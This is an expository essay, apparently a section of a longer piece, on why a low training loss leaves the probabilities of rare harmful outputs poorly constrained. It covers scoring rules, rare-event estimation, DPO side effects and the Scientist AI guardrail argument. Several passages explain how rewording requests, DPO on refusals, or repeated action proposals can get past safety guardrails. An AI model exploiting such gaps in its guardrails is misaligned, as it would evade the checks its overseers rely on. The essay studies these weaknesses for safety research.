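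All these methods estimate q, not p, but one of Angell and colleagues' results is also relevant to q's accuracy. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was 5 × 10⁻¹². Rewording the question as a request for ways to belittle someone based on their gender raised the probability to 0.0015, which is 300 million times higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability from 0.0002 to 0.45.

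These are the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, and the smallest estimates are the least reliable. But if two requests mean nearly the same thing, the right probabilities should be similar, whatever they are. A model whose probabilities for the two differ by several orders of magnitude must then have a large relative error on at least one. Safety training also shaped these probabilities, so log loss may not be the source of the error.

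## Changing the loss or the training data

Many losses besides log loss are lowest at the true probabilities, and some of them penalise errors on rare outputs much more heavily. Developers can also change the training data by making rare outputs more common or by adding examples of outputs the model should avoid. These changes constrain the probabilities of rare outputs more strongly, but they help much less with the shortage of evidence about how often those outputs occur.

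### How proper scoring rules differ

Suppose an operator wants to block a request if the probability of a harmful reply is above some threshold t. Let the penalty be t for blocking a request that would have had a harmless reply, and 1 − t for letting a harmful reply through. Blocking then has the lower expected penalty exactly when the true probability p is above t. An operator who relies on a model's probability q makes the wrong choice if t lies between p and q, and that mistake adds |p − t| to the expected penalty.

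A proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event adds up the costs of such decisions over all thresholds, as Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) explain in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. The rules differ only in the weight w(t) they give to each threshold. Reporting q instead of p raises the expected loss by

∫ (t − p) w(t) dt, taken from p to q.

If the weight is positive everywhere, this is positive whenever q differs from p. The weight function therefore affects how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum, but not where the minimum lies.

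Squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the event occurs and q² if it doesn't, has a constant weight. Log loss has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is close to 1/t when t is small. Boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, implicitly uses a rule whose weight is proportional to the log-loss weight raised to the power 3/2. The Itakura–Saito loss has the weight 1/t², so the added loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio p/q.

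The table shows the expected cost of three errors under each rule.

| Rule | p = 10⁻⁶, q = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶, q = 10⁻⁹ | Fair coin, q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0000010 | 0.0000000000010 | 0.0025 |
| Log loss | 0.00099 | 0.0000059 | 0.0050 |
| Boosting loss | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0050 |
| Itakura–Saito | 5.9 | 992 | 0.0058 |

Under squared error, the penalty for the small mistake about the coin is 2,500 times the penalty for the thousandfold overestimate. Under log loss, it is five times as large. Boosting loss reverses the order and penalises the overestimate six times as heavily as the coin error, and Itakura–Saito penalises it about a thousand times as heavily. Log loss is therefore already strict by ordinary standards, since it penalises the overestimate a thousand times as heavily as squared error does.

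*Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) makes the opposite complaint, that log loss is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. If two theories give an event probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion, and the event occurs, their log losses on it differ by 6.9 nats. That is enough to cancel an advantage of 0.001 nats on each of 6,900 other observations. Their squared errors differ by only 0.000002. Selten also wanted the penalty for confusing two distributions to be the same whichever of them is true, which holds for squared error but not for log loss. This demand is reasonable for comparing theories about common events, but not for estimating the chance of an accident, where the difference between one in a million and one in a billion may decide whether to go ahead.

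Buja and colleagues raise a similar concern about log loss. The weight it puts on errors grows without limit near 0 and 1, so a simple model may fit extreme probabilities at the expense of accuracy at the threshold that matters for the decision. They recommend a weight function that peaks at that threshold. An operator who cares whether a probability is above one in 100,000 could put the peak there.

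### The price of a scale-free rule

Itakura–Saito loss looks like the obvious remedy, since it penalises a thousandfold error equally at every level of rarity. The difficulty is that training never observes p. It observes only whether the event occurred, and the loss on a single observation is

1/q + ln q − 1 if the event occurs, and ln q if it does not.

With q at one in a million, the loss is about a million when the event occurs and −13.8 when it doesn't. Negative values are harmless in themselves, because only differences in loss matter. But ln q has no lower limit, so a model can keep reducing its loss by pushing q towards zero until the event occurs. Buja and colleagues show that losses stay bounded below only if the weight grows more slowly than 1/t² near zero, a condition Itakura–Saito narrowly fails.

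The effect on training follows from the slope of the loss with respect to the output's logit. If y is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the slope for any of these rules is

(q − y) × q(1 − q) w(q).

For log loss the second factor is 1. For Itakura–Saito it is (1 − q)/q, or about 1/q, so the average slope is close to 1 − p/q. This is a strong signal even for very rare events, since it depends only on the ratio p/q. But individual replies contribute very unequally to the average. If p and q are both one in a million, each reply without the event contributes a slope of about 1, and each reply with it contributes about minus one million. In batches of 1,000 replies, about 999 batches out of 1,000 push the logit down slightly, and the remaining one pushes it up about a thousand times as hard.

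The noise grows by the same factor as the signal. Suppose q is two in a million and p is one in a million. Under log loss the average slope is 0.000001, and its standard deviation from reply to reply is 0.001. Under Itakura–Saito the figures are 0.5 and 500. In both cases the noise is a thousand times the signal, so it takes about a million replies for the average slope to be as large as its standard error. A different weight function changes how far the model moves in response to each reply, but it doesn't add information to the replies. Adam may also cancel much of the change, because it rescales each parameter's steps.

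Changing the scoring rule also doesn't stop a model from hedging between cases it can't tell apart, because every strictly proper rule, including log loss, favours the average of their probabilities. Squared error between log probabilities favours the geometric mean instead, which in the earlier example of one in a thousand or one in a million is 3 × 10⁻⁵ rather than 5 × 10⁻⁴. But it isn't a proper scoring rule, and it would train the model to understate the overall rate.

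The choice of rule can still matter when a model is too limited to get everything right, because the weight then determines which errors remain. Buja and colleagues expect larger gains for simple models, such as linear ones, than for flexible models. Some evidence suggests that the choice also matters for large pretrained networks. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned two models that predict numerical values from tables of data, and found that changing the scoring rule changed their performance. Training on a given rule did not always produce the best score on that rule. The experiments concerned whole distributions of numerical outcomes, so they provide little evidence about one-in-a-million events.

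Replacing a language model's log loss with another proper scoring rule would require the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur. With three or more possible outcomes, log loss is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what occurred. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, credits the original result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill and removes a technical condition from it. For single tokens, softmax already computes all the probabilities. For whole replies, a penalty on the total probability of harmful ones would require estimating that total at every training step, which takes many samples.

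### Forecasts with the wrong tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule for numerical outcomes can reliably separate forecasts by their tails. A forecast's tail here is how quickly the probability of exceeding x falls as x grows.

Their argument uses a mixture. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail, and let a forecaster report M = λF + (1 − λ)G, where λ is small. Write S(A, B) for the average loss of forecast A when B is true. Averages over a mixture split into their parts, so

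(1 − λ) S(M, G) = S(M, M) − λ S(M, F).

Since the rule is proper, S(M, M) is at most S(G, M), and S(M, F) is at least S(F, F). Substituting both and splitting S(G, M) in the same way gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

If the scores are finite, the excess loss on the left approaches zero as λ does. But M has the heavy tail of F for any λ above zero, so a forecast can score arbitrarily close to the best possible score and still have the wrong kind of tail.

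For example, suppose the damage from an accident, in millions of dollars, exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The heavier-tailed distribution has the same mean but gives that event probability 1/(1 + x)². Mixing one part per million of it into the true distribution raises the expected log loss by at most 0.0000002 nats. But the forecast probability is 11,000 times too high for damage above 30 million dollars, and about 10³³ times too high for damage above 100 million.

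The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a fixed, finite set of outcomes, such as a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Its proof relies on going ever further out in the tails, where the ratio between them grows without limit, but a finite set has a least likely outcome with a fixed probability. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected loss for a yes-or-no event rises as q moves away from p, so a low enough excess loss rules out any given error, though for a rare output under log loss it has to be extremely low.

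The inequality does carry over, and it explains why the Itakura–Saito loss is so noisy. Let F be a forecast that gives the harmful completion probability 1. Mixing about a thousandth of F into the true distribution raises a probability of one in a million to one in a thousand. The bracket in the inequality is then the loss on a harmful reply for a forecaster who gave it one in a million, minus the loss for a forecaster who was certain of it. If a rule's losses always lie between 0 and 1, the thousandfold overestimate can add no more than about 0.001 to the average loss. Under Itakura–Saito it adds 5.9, so the loss on one harmful reply must be at least 5,900 even for a forecaster who had the right probability. (It is in fact about a million.) Any proper rule that penalizes this error heavily on average must also assign a very large loss to single harmful replies.

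One consequence of the theorem still holds in full for log loss and squared error. A low loss can't establish that a model will never produce an output whose true probability is zero, because the excess loss from giving that output a tiny probability can be arbitrarily small.

Using several proper rules at once does not avoid the theorem either, even though a forecast that does well on one could do badly on another. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. Suppose that when G is the true distribution, every forecast with a heavier tail scores worse than G by at least some fixed amount on at least one rule in the collection. Then, if a heavier-tailed distribution is true instead, the penalties for forecasting G have no upper limit across the collection. The collection could be used to distinguish a correct tail from an incorrect one, but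 it would be useless for ranking imperfect forecasts, which is the main reason for using scoring rules.

### Checking the tail directly

Allen and colleagues propose testing the tail on its own, with a property they call tail calibration. It requires that the ratio of the number of outcomes above a threshold to the number forecast approach 1 as the threshold rises. It also requires that when an outcome exceeds a high threshold, the size of the excess follow the distribution that the forecast gave for such cases.

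Either part can fail on its own. If a forecast gives every outcome above the threshold ten times its true probability, it still looks right about how far outcomes exceed the threshold, but they exceed it only a tenth as often as forecast. In another of their examples, a forecaster predicts the right number of large outcomes on average but has no information about when they will come, so it badly underestimates their size when they do.

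An average can also hide errors that cancel. If a forecaster's tail probabilities are randomly either 1.5 times or half the true values, the overall count and the sizes still come out right, so the forecaster passes both checks. Detecting the problem requires a stricter version of the test, which groups the forecasts and checks each group separately.

Harmful replies have no natural numerical size, so only the check on counts applies to them directly. This check adds up a model's probabilities for harmful replies over many requests and compares the total with the number that occurred in independent data. If the probabilities add up to 50 and there were 5 harmful replies, the model's estimates are about ten times too high overall. Repeating the comparison within groups of requests with similar predicted probabilities would reveal some of the errors that cancel in the total. These comparisons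 are more informative about rare outputs than the average loss, which is dominated by millions of harmless replies, but they still require data with enough harmful replies.

### Scoring estimates when the true value is known

Itakura–Saito loss works much better when the evaluator knows the true probability, because the expected loss can then be calculated from a formula without waiting for rare events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* introduced such a benchmark. It feeds three small language models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of tokens of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The task is to estimate how often a particular token is the model's top choice. This frequency is a property of the model, so these losses score methods of estimating the model's behaviour, not the model's accuracy about the world.

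The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model to get the true values. They chose 256 tokens for each kind of input, with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens.

The benchmark compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. Its best version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so n inputs yield n² artificial activations. Importance sampling had the lower Itakura–Saito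 loss.

That comparison required an adjustment, because many estimates were exactly zero and their Itakura–Saito loss was therefore infinite. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's estimates that moved them closer to the true values. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody would have the true values in practice, and proposes a loss that stays finite instead. The Shifted-Power Bregman loss uses the weight function

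w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

where ε here is a small constant, not the excess loss. It prevents the weight from becoming infinite at zero. The exponent α sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates. Without the shift, α = 0 gives squared error, α = 1 gives log loss for small probabilities, and α = 2 gives Itakura–Saito. At α = 1.5, over- and underestimates by the same factor cost the same, which is why the two errors for boosting loss in the earlier table came out equal. Above 1.5, underestimates cost more.

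To compare tokens of different rarity, the paper multiplies each token's loss by its true probability to the power α − 2, which makes the result depend almost entirely on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one. An estimate of zero now gives a large but finite loss, about 3,000 for a token with a frequency of one in a billion at the paper's setting for α = 2.

The paper also introduces an estimation method that works in stages. Each stage keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and generates variations of them. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so a very small probability is computed as a product of moderate ones. At α = 1.5 this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. At α = 2 the order reversed, because the scoring rule heavily penalizes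 underestimates and quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

The reversal means that the ranking of such methods depends on which error the evaluator considers worse. Someone auditing a system for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that overestimates, while someone who has to investigate every alarm may not. Both methods are inaccurate, and an accurate one would rank first at any α. The evidence is also limited to tiny models and random inputs. At a frequency of one in a billion, even the "true" values are estimated from about four occurrences each, with a relative standard error of 48 percent.

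### Keeping the rare examples and thinning the common ones

If the harmful replies in a data set are already labelled, developers can give them more weight by discarding most of the harmless ones. For example, if a log of 100 million replies to one request contains 100 harmful ones, developers can keep all 100 and keep each harmless reply with probability one in 10,000, which leaves about 10,000 harmless replies. Harmful replies then make up about 1 percent of the smaller set, and a classifier trained on it will learn that share.

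To recover the original probability, one divides the odds by 10,000. In terms of logits, this means subtracting a constant:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(q′/(1 − q′)) − ln(10,000),

where q′ is the probability learned from the thinned data. Here the odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to a million. King and Zeng (2001) popularised this correction in political science with *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, where the rare events were wars and the common ones were years of peace.

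Thinning the harmless replies loses almost no precision. The relative error of the estimated odds is roughly the square root of [1/(number of harmful replies) + 1/(number of harmless replies)]. This is 10.0 percent with all 100 million replies and 10.05 percent with the thinned set, because the same 100 harmful replies account for nearly all of the error in both cases.

Thinning does, however, greatly increase how much an error adds to the average loss. An estimate with twice the true odds adds 0.00000031 nats per reply in the full data and 0.0030 nats per reply in the thinned data, nearly ten thousand times as much. Over all the replies in each set, the error adds about 31 nats in the full data and about 30 in the thinned data. The full data therefore already contains the evidence against the wrong estimate, spread over 100 million replies. Thinning concentrates that evidence in fewer replies,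 where much larger effects no longer obscure it during training.

The method depends on knowing which replies are harmful. Nobody can read 100 million replies, so an automatic detector has to label most of them. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, it adds about 1,000 false positives to the 100 real ones, and the estimate is eleven times the true value. People can check the flagged replies and remove the false positives. Harmful replies that the detector missed are harder to find, and if it missed half, the estimate is half what it should be.

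The correction also requires the true base rate, or the fraction of harmless replies that survived the thinning. Developers can easily know that fraction when they do the thinning themselves. If they add harmful examples written by testers or generated by another model, they can no longer tell from the data how common such replies are. They then have to estimate the base rate from other evidence to calculate the constant to subtract, and a tenfold error in that rate makes all the corrected odds of harmful against harmless replies about ten times too high or too low. Invented examples may also differ from the harmful replies that would really occur.

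Developers can easily correct the probability of a single token inside a language model by subtracting 9.2 from its logit. But a harmful reply usually consists of many ordinary tokens, so no single logit controls its probability. Developers can more easily train a separate classifier to predict from the request how likely a harmful reply is, then use its corrected probability to check the language model. If they train the language model on the enriched data without the correction, it will learn to write a harmful reply about one time in a hundred.

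Finally, 100 examples are enough to estimate one probability in one context, but not separate probabilities in many contexts. If the 100 harmful replies are spread over 50 kinds of request, each kind has two on average, and the relative error for a typical kind is about 70 percent.

### Training on outputs to avoid

Sometimes there are no natural occurrences to keep, or the aim is simply to make an output less likely. Developers can then show the model examples labelled as unacceptable. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck and colleagues, 2019) did this to reduce repetition. Besides the usual log loss on the correct token, the training adds a penalty of

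−ln(1 − q)

for each token on a list of unwanted ones, which in that work included words that had already appeared in the text.

This penalty is exactly the log loss on a yes-or-no forecast when the event does not occur, so each negative example works like an extra observation without the unwanted output. If developers add the penalty with weight λ to every prediction in a context, the minimum moves from q = p to

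q = p/(1 + λ).

With λ = 9, a perfectly trained model would give a one-in-a-million output a probability of one in 10 million. This is an improvement if the model is writing replies, but if it is used to estimate how often an accident happens, the penalty makes its estimate ten times too low.

The penalty also weakens as the output becomes rarer, because its slope with respect to the output's logit is q. At one in a million, it has almost no effect. A stronger alternative is to train the model to increase its log loss on the unwanted output. The slope then stays close to 1 however small q gets, so training keeps pushing the probability down and can damage the rest of the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training chatbots, uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Its pressure eases once the gap between their log probabilities has grown enough relative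 to the original model, however small the rejected reply's own probability is. Like the other two methods, DPO isn't designed to make the model's probabilities match the true ones.

A list of examples can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible harmful replies, so its value depends on how much training with it also lowers the probability of harmful replies that are not on the list. If every output had an independent logit, reducing the probability of one harmful reply from one in a thousand to almost zero would make every other reply, including the other harmful ones, about 0.1 percent more probable. Any reduction in the probability of unlisted harmful replies therefore comes from parameters that several outputs share.

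Sharing can also raise the probability of the wrong outputs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues (2024) found that training a model with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals over others, its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. The model represented the preferred and rejected replies so similarly that lowering the probability of the rejected reply also lowered that of the preferred one, and the probability went to replies with the opposite meaning. Choosing pairs that differed more reduced the problem.

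In ordinary safety training, the effect clearly does spread, since chatbots refuse many harmful requests that nobody listed. But the large effects of rewording in Angell and colleagues' experiments suggest that it spreads unevenly. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause failures and trains on them, has a similar weakness. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* notes that the benefits of adversarial training generally transfer poorly from one search method to another.

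The same paper suggests a way to train against failures that no one has found. If an estimate of a rare output's probability is a smooth function of the model's parameters, developers could use gradient descent to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training because the estimate comes from failures that the search has found, but activation extrapolation needs no such examples. The paper illustrates the difference with a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

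So far this is only a proposal. The experiments estimated probabilities but did not try to lower them, and activation extrapolation was the less accurate approach. Training against an imperfect estimate could also lower the estimate without changing the true probability.

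## What this means for safety arguments about predictors

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by building systems that predict instead of pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed such a system, Scientist AI, in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published a formal argument for its safety in 2026. The argument concerns rare and harmful events, and a low loss guarantees the least about the probabilities of such events. However, the argument doesn't assume that a low loss makes every probability right.

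### The Scientist AI argument

The design centers on a predictor that answers questions about the world with probabilities. Its training data separate facts, such as measurements, from claims, such as sentences from a website. A claim is recorded only as something its author wrote. This is meant to make the predictor estimate whether a claim is true instead of imitating the people who make it.

The predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the probability of a harm the developers have specified. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

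The safety argument has three main premises:

1. The training objective J is zero for the Bayesian posterior and positive for every other predictor.
2. Among predictors with the same value of J, only a small fraction are dangerous. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit the developers choose. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).)
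3. Training does not favour the dangerous ones, because it ignores the consequences of predictions. Developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor for anything that its answers bring about in the world.

To turn these premises into a bound, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can raise that fraction within a band. At every stage of training,

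probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. The bound holds because the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is too. It is harder to show that C_bad and R_shell are small. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, and the paper gives only an informal argument that it is small.

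The bound does not depend on how low the loss is. Accuracy matters for a separate, simpler result, that a predictor converging to the posterior becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. That result assumes the posterior would be safe enough, which the rule for single answers does not ensure. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would pass 100 releases that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.09, but if the increases add up, the odds of harm rise about 8,000-fold.

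### From model to posterior, and from posterior to truth

J measures only how far the model is from the posterior, which can itself be far from the truth. The learner that used Laplace's rule would have had a J of zero, even though its estimate was a thousand times too high.

More computing power can bring a model closer to the posterior, but if the posterior itself is inaccurate, improving it takes better data or a better prior. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that their theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. Their definition of danger also uses the posterior's probabilities, so if the posterior badly underestimates some risk, a predictor that approves the risky action may not count as dangerous.

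Developers also can't compute J directly, because computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a model of the whole world. They would need a substitute objective with the same minimum, and that objective's lowest value might be as hard to estimate as the entropy floor of text.

### Generators and guardrails

A low log loss limits how often a model writes replies that should almost never occur, which helps when the danger is that the model assigns too much probability to a harmful reply. It is much less useful for a guardrail, which is dangerous if it assigns too little probability to harm, because a low loss hardly limits how far the guardrail can underestimate a rare harm.

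The guardrail in Scientist AI compares log-odds. It withholds an answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α,

where α is a threshold set by the developers. Suppose that, according to the posterior, releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand. The log-odds rise by 6.9, which any sensible threshold would catch. A predictor that says one in a million in both cases sees no increase and lets the answer through.

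That predictor's absolute error is less than 0.001, and the paper's accuracy results concern absolute differences. They rely on the assumption that, as training continues, the predictor comes within some margin δ of the posterior on nearly all the queries it receives, and that δ shrinks towards zero. Eventually δ would be small enough to rule out the error in this example, but the assumption doesn't specify how much training that takes. Until then, the guardrail could miss a thousandfold increase in risk even if every answer were within 0.001 of the posterior.

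Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins to allow for such errors, but an absolute margin is hard to use here. If the predictor assigns a probability of one in a million and may be off by 0.001, the posterior could be anywhere from zero to about one in a thousand. A guardrail that allowed for the whole range would block almost everything.

In his earlier essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio traced the two kinds of error to the hypotheses a model considers. If it wrongly treats a false hypothesis as plausible, it may reject some harmless actions. Missing a plausible hypothesis is much more serious, because the model can then be confidently wrong about harm. For example, if a hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in a thousand is the only one that predicts a disaster, omitting it reduces the estimated risk from one in a thousand to almost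 nothing.

Sampling from the model does not reveal the omission, because the model almost never generates a hypothesis that it gives a tiny probability. Bengio suggests searching more widely for hypotheses and making sure the model at least considers every theory humans have written down. It could then miss only theories that humans have also missed.

### Ten thousand underestimates

A hypothetical example shows how little a whole pattern of such errors could cost. Bengio and colleagues leave the form of J open, so suppose it is log loss measured against the posterior. Suppose also that 1 percent of the training weight goes to questions about harm, spread evenly over a million of them. Each question then has a weight of 10⁻⁸. On 10,000 of these questions, the posterior gives harm a probability of one in a thousand, but the predictor gives one in a million. Each underestimate adds 0.0059 nats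 on its own question, so the average loss rises by

10,000 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.0059 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

If all the other questions were about fair coins, predicting 49.95 percent for every coin would add about as much. But if the system approved one action for each of the 10,000 questions, the expected number of those actions that cause the harm, under the posterior, would be about ten.

The paper requires developers to give safety questions a minimum share of the training weight, so errors on them count towards the loss. But the minimum applies to the whole group, not to each question. Even if safety questions had all the weight, the 10,000 underestimates would add only 0.00006 nats to the loss, so a low loss alone cannot rule them out.

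### Why the argument does not rest on low loss

The paper argues that, among predictors with the same loss, very few have the pattern of errors needed to keep a particular harmful plan going. An enormous number of other combinations of errors would give the same loss.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were healthy at first. Causing it would probably take a long series of replies to each user, all of which the guardrail would have to judge safe. Suppose that there are 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, and that one predictor in a hundred makes any given error. If the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is

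0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The figures are only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is whatever the actual fraction turns out to be.

Training could still concentrate on these few predictors, but only if dangerousness happened to coincide with something the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. The paper applies the same reasoning to a network that has developed its own hidden goals. To cause the harm, such a network would also have to produce the rare pattern of errors, which training does not reward.

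An appendix supports the rarity claim with a geometric argument. In the simplest case, the possible combinations of errors at a given loss are spread evenly over a sphere with one dimension for each independent error. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. On average, those 10,000 account for 1 percent of the squared error. If they must account for at least 2 percent to cause the harm, the paper's formula limits the fraction of combinations that are dangerous to about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

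But real losses are more sensitive in some directions than in others, and according to the paper, its estimate weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Under log loss, errors about rare harms normally do lie in such directions. Changing a log-odds by a small amount d adds about p(1 − p)d²/2 to the loss. At p = 0.001 this is about 1/250 of the increase for a fair coin, so the error in log-odds can be about 16 times as large for the same increase in loss. At p = 0.000001 it can be about 500 times as large. Predictors with the same loss could therefore differ widely in the log-odds they assign to rare harms.

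Large errors make a predictor dangerous only if they also go in a harmful direction, such as underestimating risk. If each of 10,000 errors were independent and equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate, only one predictor in 10^3,010 would underestimate every time. This result depends more on independence than on the equal chance of over- and underestimates, and independence is doubtful for neural networks because their outputs share parameters. If one shared feature lowered the estimated risk on all 10,000 questions at once, the chance of underestimating every time would be the chance of a single error, perhaps one in a hundred.

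The paper allows for this by counting only the effective number of independent errors, but it gives no estimate of that number for a real network. It also points out that a network whose probabilities start near 50 percent is initially far from underestimating harm. But most actions are harmless, so training has to lower most of these probabilities, and it could lower some of them too far.

Neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

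They concede that the predictor can be overconfident on rare queries. This is possible because their accuracy guarantee covers only a share of the queries that come up in deployment, so the predictor's answer to a one-in-a-billion query can stay wrong without affecting the guarantee. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions.

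### Harms that need only one bad output

Some harms might take only one error, such as a guardrail letting through working instructions for a dangerous substance or a command that destroys a hospital's records.

The bound still holds for such a harm, but R_shell is no longer tiny. With the paper's illustrative odds, one predictor in a hundred would make any particular error. If an error on any one of 1,000 questions were enough to cause the harm, and the errors were independent, more than 99.99 percent of predictors would make at least one such error.

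Bengio and colleagues accordingly limit their argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction and that require either many errors or very large ones. The argument does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It is unclear how much the "very large" condition adds, because underestimating the probability of a rare harm a thousandfold is a large error in log-odds but adds almost nothing to the loss. The argument therefore does little to rule out a harm that needs only one bad output.

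Adversarial queries are also outside its scope, and they make single errors easier to find. In the example with a million safety questions, the predictor underestimates the risk on 1 percent of them. Someone who tried 300 of the questions at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. An agent that kept proposing actions until the guardrail approved one could find these errors without intending to deceive.

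### An imitator that asks for help

Another approach is to build caution into the probabilities. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) does this for an imitator, a system that learns to act like a human demonstrator. This approach addresses the danger that a generator will give harmful actions too much probability.

The imitator has a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a posterior weight. At every step it ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the guardrail's threshold.) For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability any kept model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

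For example, suppose one kept model assigns probability 0.9 to a safe action and 0.1 to a risky one, while another assigns them 0.999 and 0.001. The imitator takes the safe action with probability 0.9 and the risky one with probability 0.001, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, 0.099.

As long as the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Including the times when the imitator asks the demonstrator to pick, the action's total probability in a single step is at most twice what it would be under the demonstrator. This limits the ratio of the two probabilities, which a small excess log loss does not do for rare outputs. If the true demonstrator has prior weight w, it stays among the kept models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w.

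Over many steps, small differences can add up. Let P be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout, and let A be the number of possible actions. Apart from a small logarithmic correction, the paper bounds the probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true demonstrator stays among the kept models, by

t²s / [ln(t²s/(27P))]³, where s = A × (24/w + 12)/α³.

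The bound is zero for an event that the demonstrator would never cause. For other events it falls extremely slowly as P falls. Take two possible actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.005 and 1,000 steps. The bound is then below 1 only if P is less than about 10^−42,800. (Applying the factor of two at every step does better here, since it gives a useful limit once P is below about 10⁻³⁰¹.)

The constant s also limits how often the imitator asks for help. The expected sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking is at most s. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often.

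In a toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, with about half a million possible demonstrators to consider. Averaged over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit because of unsuitable recommendations. If all the models started with equal weight, s would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theoretical limit was far too loose. But the limit grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, where w is the true demonstrator's prior weight. If w were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is plausible for a description only 100 bits long, s would exceed 10¹²⁰.

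The guarantees require the true demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings. Developers also have to set α well below w without knowing w, and they need a demonstrator available whenever the imitator asks. The bound on bad events also assumes that the environment and the demonstrator react the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action.

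A guardrail should use the highest estimate of harm among the plausible models, not the lowest, which is the least cautious. Bengio's essay proposes a similar rule, which is to reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts serious harm.

### Why a Bayesian imitator leaves room for the unprecedented

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities its models give an action instead of taking the lowest. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an imitator must therefore give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take.

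For any computer program that models the demonstrator, a second program can make the same predictions until some event first happens, then switch to a different, simple behaviour. If this takes 20 extra bits of code and the prior halves with every bit, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. The data cannot change that ratio before the event, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. When the event happens, the imitator gives the new behaviour a probability of about one in a million, even if no human demonstrator would ever do it.

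This error is in the posterior itself, so training to a lower loss cannot remove it. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not happened yet, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly.

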